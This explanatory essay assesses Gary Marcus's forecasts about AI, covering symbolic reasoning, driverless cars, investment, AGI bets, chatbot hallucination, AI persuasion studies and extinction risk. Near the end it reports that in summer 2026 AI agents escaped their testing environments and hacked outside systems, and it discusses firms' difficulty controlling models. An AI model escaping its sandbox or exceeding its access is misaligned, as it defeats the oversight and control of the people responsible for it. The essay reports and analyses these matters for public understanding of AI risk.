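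But Lean only checked the proof; by Alpöge's account, the ideas came from him and Claude. Human mathematicians use Lean too, and nobody concludes that their brains lack the mechanisms for reasoning. The code itself also poses a problem for Marcus's argument. To write it, a model had to handle variables and rules correctly on an enormous scale, which is the skill that Browning and LeCun thought a network could learn. But the finished code does not show how many failed attempts Lean rejected, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the model was without help.

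GenOlympiad offers a cleaner comparison because Hu and colleagues used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in two ways. It either rewrote the prompts for an ordinary image model, GPT-Image-2.5, or wrote a program that drew the picture. The figures are the percentage of tasks in which the picture met every requirement.

| | All tasks | Working out an unstated answer | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning |
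|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 alone | 14.9 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | 33.0 | 55.8 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol drawing by program | 37.5 | 53.3 | 31.6 | 28.2 |

Rewriting the prompts accounts for most of the improvement. It did as well as the program on tasks like the dice, where the system first has to work out a combination that gives the right total. The program did better on exact quantities and positions, so in this test symbolic code helped more with carrying out a plan than with making one.

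Marcus's 80 percent forecast that AGI would need symbols can be read in two ways. If a network that uses symbolic software counts, he is very likely to be right, but few of his opponents would disagree, since any capable system will use software. If the symbols have to be part of whatever comes up with the ideas, the Riemann proof is evidence against him.

### Driverless cars and radiology

In 2022 Marcus complained that companies had shown off driverless cars without delivering them. Alphabet's Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

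That same month, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The case closely resembles Marcus's example of the worker with the stop sign, because people had temporarily changed the rules of a road and the cars failed to act on what those people were doing.

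Both records can be accurate, because nearly all of those miles were ordinary ones. A system can be much safer than people on average and still, in a rare situation, do something that hardly any person would do. Cars that share software can also make the same mistake together, as several did here. Marcus was right that outliers would continue to cause trouble, but they have not kept driverless cars off the road, and Waymo can limit the damage by withdrawing from roads where its cars do badly.

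In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it. The radiologists using AI raised no more false alarms. The AI supported radiologists rather than replacing them, so the trial shows a useful tool but not yet the automated radiologist that Marcus said companies had promised.

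### Investment

Marcus's forecast of a "winter of deflated expectations" depended on AI remaining unreliable, and in November 2026 he wrote that it was still not trustworthy enough for many applications. Yet investors kept funding AI for more than four years after the essay. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to a caption in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The forecast had no date, so it could still come true, but investors have been far more patient than the essay suggested.

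The listing came during what Marcus called a stock market correction. One reader of Aaronson's blog said Anthropic's shares fell 12 to 14 percent the next day. An AI winter would mean that companies could no longer raise money, so a fall in share prices alone does not count as one.

Marcus has also widened his explanation. At a conference in Dubai in December 2026, he compared AI companies to airlines because of their thin margins and growing competition from Google and Amazon, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He said that about 90 percent of companies investing in AI had seen no return. He added that a crash might even help, because venture capital had narrowed research to large language models. If price competition did drive investors away, he would be right about the winter but wrong about its cause,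 since competition can ruin companies whose product works.

### The bets and the forecasts

Marcus answered Musk's remark about 2029 with an open letter in May 2022, offering to bet him $100,000. It listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
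- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three. He never took the bet, and Marcus said in Dubai that a $1 million offer in 2024 had gone unanswered too.

There is no judge because there was no bet, but AI is closer to passing some of the five tests than others. The best systems did far worse than people on the film benchmarks of 2026. The Riemann proof is far longer than 10,000 lines, but an expert guided it. AI may be closest to passing the test of converting proofs. However, Torres describes a paper arguing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not match the written one, and a translation has to be faithful as well as valid. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 97 percent chance that AI would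 pass at least three of the five tests before 2030, though the site's forecasters had been too optimistic about Alexander's bet.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus. Under the terms they agreed in December 2024, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, with the money going to charity. Seven of the tasks are of the same kind as following new films and novels, mastering new video games and writing legal briefs without invented cases. The other three are to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, each with little or no human involvement. Brundage therefore needs AI to do at least one of those three, even if it can do the other seven. The argument over Alpöge's role has some bearing on the bet, since a discovery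 that an expert guided for months would not qualify.

In Dubai, Marcus's "number one prediction" was that AGI would not arrive in 2027. That is a much safer forecast than the "likely decades" of his 2022 essay. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. If Hassabis is right, Marcus's 2022 forecast was wrong, though he could still be right about 2027. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, disagrees with Marcus even about 2027. In November he gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028.

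These forecasts define AGI differently. Legg's minimal AGI is a system that can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether a system that knows only the science of 1911 could come up with general relativity, which few people could do. Marcus emphasizes reliability in unfamiliar situations. To support this emphasis, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If a system met Legg's current standard in 2027 but still made odd mistakes in unusual cases, Legg could say that minimal AGI had arrived while Marcus could say that AGI had not.

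## The December 2022 essay on ChatGPT and Marcus's view of AI risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Marcus soon published a warning about it in his newsletter, and in December Scientific American ran an adapted version as his third essay. Marcus expressed more alarm in the newsletter post, *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, where he called such systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society," a phrase missing from the magazine version.

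### The argument

Marcus described LLMs as models of how people use words, not of how the world works. Their output is often true because people often write true things, but he thought the models had no way of checking it. They therefore hallucinate, producing plausible, confident statements that are false. A user who asks why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk may get the answer that it balances the milk's nutrients. Marcus also mistakenly quoted as a geographical blunder the sentence "Egypt is a transcontinental country because it is located in both Africa and Asia," which is true, since the Sinai Peninsula is in Asia.

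Marcus noted that Russian troll farms spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 US election, while by late 2022 anyone could own a custom-trained model for less than $500,000. The models' unreliability would not deter propagandists, because false statements can serve their purpose. A 2016 report from the research organization RAND described Russia's "firehose of falsehood," a strategy that uses volume to leave people unsure what to believe. Marcus concluded that LLMs were almost certain to flood society with misinformation.

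Marcus gave three main examples. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, three days after its release, following reports that it could produce scientific and political misinformation. Shawn Oakley, an independent researcher, asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines "in the style of disinformation," and it invented a medical journal study in which the COVID-19 vaccine worked for about 2 people in 100. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong.

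Oakley asked for a falsehood and got one, while most people posting on Stack Overflow were presumably trying to help. A more accurate model would solve Stack Overflow's problem but do little to stop someone who wants lies.

### How often chatbots are wrong

In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on difficult factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost always answered and was wrong 75 percent of the time. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 percent of the questions and got 26 percent wrong. It gave slightly fewer correct answers than the older model, so its lower error rate came from declining to answer more often. OpenAI's researchers blamed tests that reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know."

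This counts against Marcus's statement that LLMs contain "literally no mechanisms" for checking the truth. A model that can withhold many of its wrong answers must have some information about which of its answers are likely to be right. But the newer model was still wrong more than half the time when it answered.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested a more ordinary use, answering questions about the news. In October 2025 they reported that journalists had reviewed about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants and found a significant problem in 45 percent and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than both tests and may do better.

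### Why Stack Overflow declined

Marcus feared that worthless answers would make Stack Overflow untrustworthy and drive programmers away. People now ask only a small fraction of the number of questions they asked there in 2022, but the best evidence points to a cause other than worthless answers.

In a 2024 paper, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to the other sites, within six months of ChatGPT's release. The drop was larger for the most widely used programming languages. They found no significant change in the quality of posts, as measured by readers' votes.

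If bad answers had driven people away, those votes should have fallen. Programmers seem to have left because they could ask a chatbot instead. The ban may have kept out the worst answers, so the case does not show what would have happened without it. Marcus was right about the danger to the site, but he expected the damage to come from ChatGPT's mistakes, and more of it seems to have come from ChatGPT's usefulness.

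### Machine-written text and elections

The volume of machine-written text has grown much as Marcus expected. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in October 2025 that AI was producing about half of new English-language articles on the web, although people had written most of the articles in its sample of Google search results. The estimate depends on detection software, which makes mistakes, and machine-written articles are not necessarily false.

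Political advertising took longer to change. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the 2026 total was more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 election cycle, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the 2026 ads. Safeguards against fakes were weak. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article about tests in which several chatbots made realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

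Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not sway voters. Republicans lost races up and down the ballot, and James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won his Senate race in Texas. But an election result is weak evidence about whether advertising works, because the losing side might have done even worse without it.

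### Persuasion in experiments and in daily life

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from everything else that happens in a campaign. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The figures below are in percentage points, and the first column compares each group with people who had chatted about something non-political.

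| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | 9.7 | 0.0 |

The last row explains most of the AI's advantage. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

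But the participants had agreed to these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily life. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Chatbots cannot make people sit through such a conversation, so the researchers think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

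The same difficulty weakens Marcus's argument about cost. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Getting people's attention still costs money, even if writing propaganda now costs almost nothing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that the large effects in experiments had carried over to the real world.

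These studies don't test part of Marcus's forecast. They measure whether people move toward a particular view, but the firehose strategy is meant to make people doubt everything, and voters who aren't persuaded by any fake video could still stop believing genuine ones.

### The four remedies

Marcus proposed that:

- social media companies and search engines remove misleading machine-generated content
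- governments consider treating misinformation somewhat like libel when it is malicious, harmful and mass-produced
- platforms verify accounts more strictly, using systems that let people prove they are human while staying anonymous
- researchers build AI that joins language models to databases and reasoning tools, the hybrid approach he has long favored

Marcus sensibly suggested limiting his libel proposal with a threshold, such as a number of items per month, which would catch a troll farm but spare someone who shares one false story. But a court would still have to decide what was false and could do little about a troll farm in a hostile country.

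He justified the last remedy by saying that LLMs are good at producing misinformation and poor at fighting it. Later evidence contradicts the second claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. Some models argued for the theory and others against it, and both could change beliefs substantially. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

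So ordinary language models can fight misinformation without the new kind of AI that Marcus wanted. But these safeguards depend on whoever controls the model. As he pointed out about Galactica, a company that withdraws a model cannot stop others from building a similar one.

### Marcus on extinction before 2026

None of the three Scientific American essays discusses human extinction, although Marcus had considered the danger from advanced AI years earlier. Marcus (2013) argued in *Unknown Unknowns* that people tend to underrate unclear, distant risks. He said in PBS's *In conversation with Gary Marcus on robots and Spike Jonze's Her* that there was no proof that machines would stay under control and that work on making them safe should start "sooner rather than later." Marcus (2014) granted in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet* that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had a point about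 superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thought that threat was many decades away and was more concerned about how much control people were already giving to automated systems.

In March 2023 Marcus signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, although he still did not think AGI was close. He explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he was worried about "mediocre AI," which is unreliable but has many users and growing access to other software. He thought the power people give a system matters more than its intelligence, and noted that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

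In May 2023, Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman*, Marcus supported Altman's idea of a government agency for AI.

Later in 2023, Marcus distinguished extinction from catastrophe in *p(doom)*, whose title is shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He thought extinction very unlikely because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. He was more worried about a disaster that killed at least 1 percent of the population. In one of his scenarios, criminals who have bet on a market crash use AI to shut down the American power grid, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and a war follows.

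In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X, and the next day the company unveiled a new version, Grok 4. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction to about 3 percent. He was thinking less of a brilliant machine than of a powerful, reckless person who puts poorly controlled AI into robots and weapons.

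### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as agreeing. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it do what people intend.

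The next day, in *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026) called Coxon's post a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of dangerous thinking at the two companies. He endorsed Coxon's description of what people there believe but not the forecast itself, saying that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon.

A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030. He did not think that machines were trying to take over or that they were superintelligent yet. He complained that nobody had explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He also accused "doomers" of making AI companies richer, because each warning convinces investors that the technology is powerful.

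Some of this conflicts with what he wrote in 2023. He said then that his own failure to imagine an extinction scenario proved little, since people had also failed to imagine airplanes and nuclear weapons. He also objected to ridiculing doomers and to arguing over who was worrying about the wrong risks. In 2026 he listed the pause letter, which he had signed, among the doomers' publicity successes.

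When asked for a detailed scenario, Yudkowsky usually answers that you can predict you will lose to a much better chess player without predicting the moves. The analogy is useful, but it assumes that greater intelligence would be as decisive in the world as it is in chess. Marcus denies this because people are numerous, widely scattered, and able to fight back.

### Does distant AGI mean low risk?

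Marcus's 2023 essay on p(doom) distinguishes the chance of doom in general from the chance of doom if superintelligence exists. For any period, such as the next ten years, the two are related as follows:

p(doom) = p(superintelligence) × p(doom if it arrives) + p(no superintelligence) × p(doom without it)

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of killing everyone within that period. Leaving aside the second part of the sum, the chance of extinction is 10 percent, close to Hubinger's estimate. Someone who agrees about the 50 percent but thinks superintelligence has only a 2 percent chance of arriving that soon gets 1 percent. So extinction in the next decade is less likely if AGI is far off. But the delay doesn't change the danger when superintelligence arrives, and Marcus accepts that it presumably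 will arrive.

More time before superintelligence arrives helps only if people use it to work on safety. Nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so even a forecast of several decades does not show that the work can wait. Marcus agreed in 2023, when he said it was reasonable to worry about superintelligent machines before they were close.

The published estimates are hard to compare, because some people count only extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*,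 doubts that anyone has a basis for such numbers. That is a good reason to distrust their precision, but it does not show that the risk is low.

### Unreliable and dangerous

Marcus calls AI both incompetent and dangerous, and it can be both because the reliability a system needs depends on its job. An attack that works only 10 percent of the time has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. An assistant that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only about a 60 percent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. These figures assume that each try or step is independent of the others, but they show how the same technology could be reliable enough for a criminal but not for an office worker.

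In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their testing environments and hacked into outside systems. This supports Marcus's claim that access makes AI dangerous well before it is superintelligent. It also supports Coxon and Hubinger, because it shows that companies have trouble controlling even their current systems.

AI's unreliability probably offers some protection against human extinction. To kill everyone, an AI would have to succeed many times against people fighting back, and one that often made mistakes would give them chances to stop it. But that protection shrinks as AI improves.

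### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In August 2023 Scientific American published an essay by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm AI is already doing. Their examples included wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They thought companies benefit when regulators worry about imaginary machines instead of what the companies are doing. Marcus made a similar complaint about doomers in 2026, though he takes the long-term risk more seriously than Bender and Hanna do.

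Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of risk. The experiments did not test how legislators divide their time or donors their money, where a trade-off is more likely.

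The two sides also want some of the same rules. In 2025 Marcus called for audits, legal liability and international treaties. On September 29, 2026, when technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, he argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that companies could not be left to regulate themselves. An outside audit could check both whether a model gives false medical advice and whether it tries to escape its test environment.
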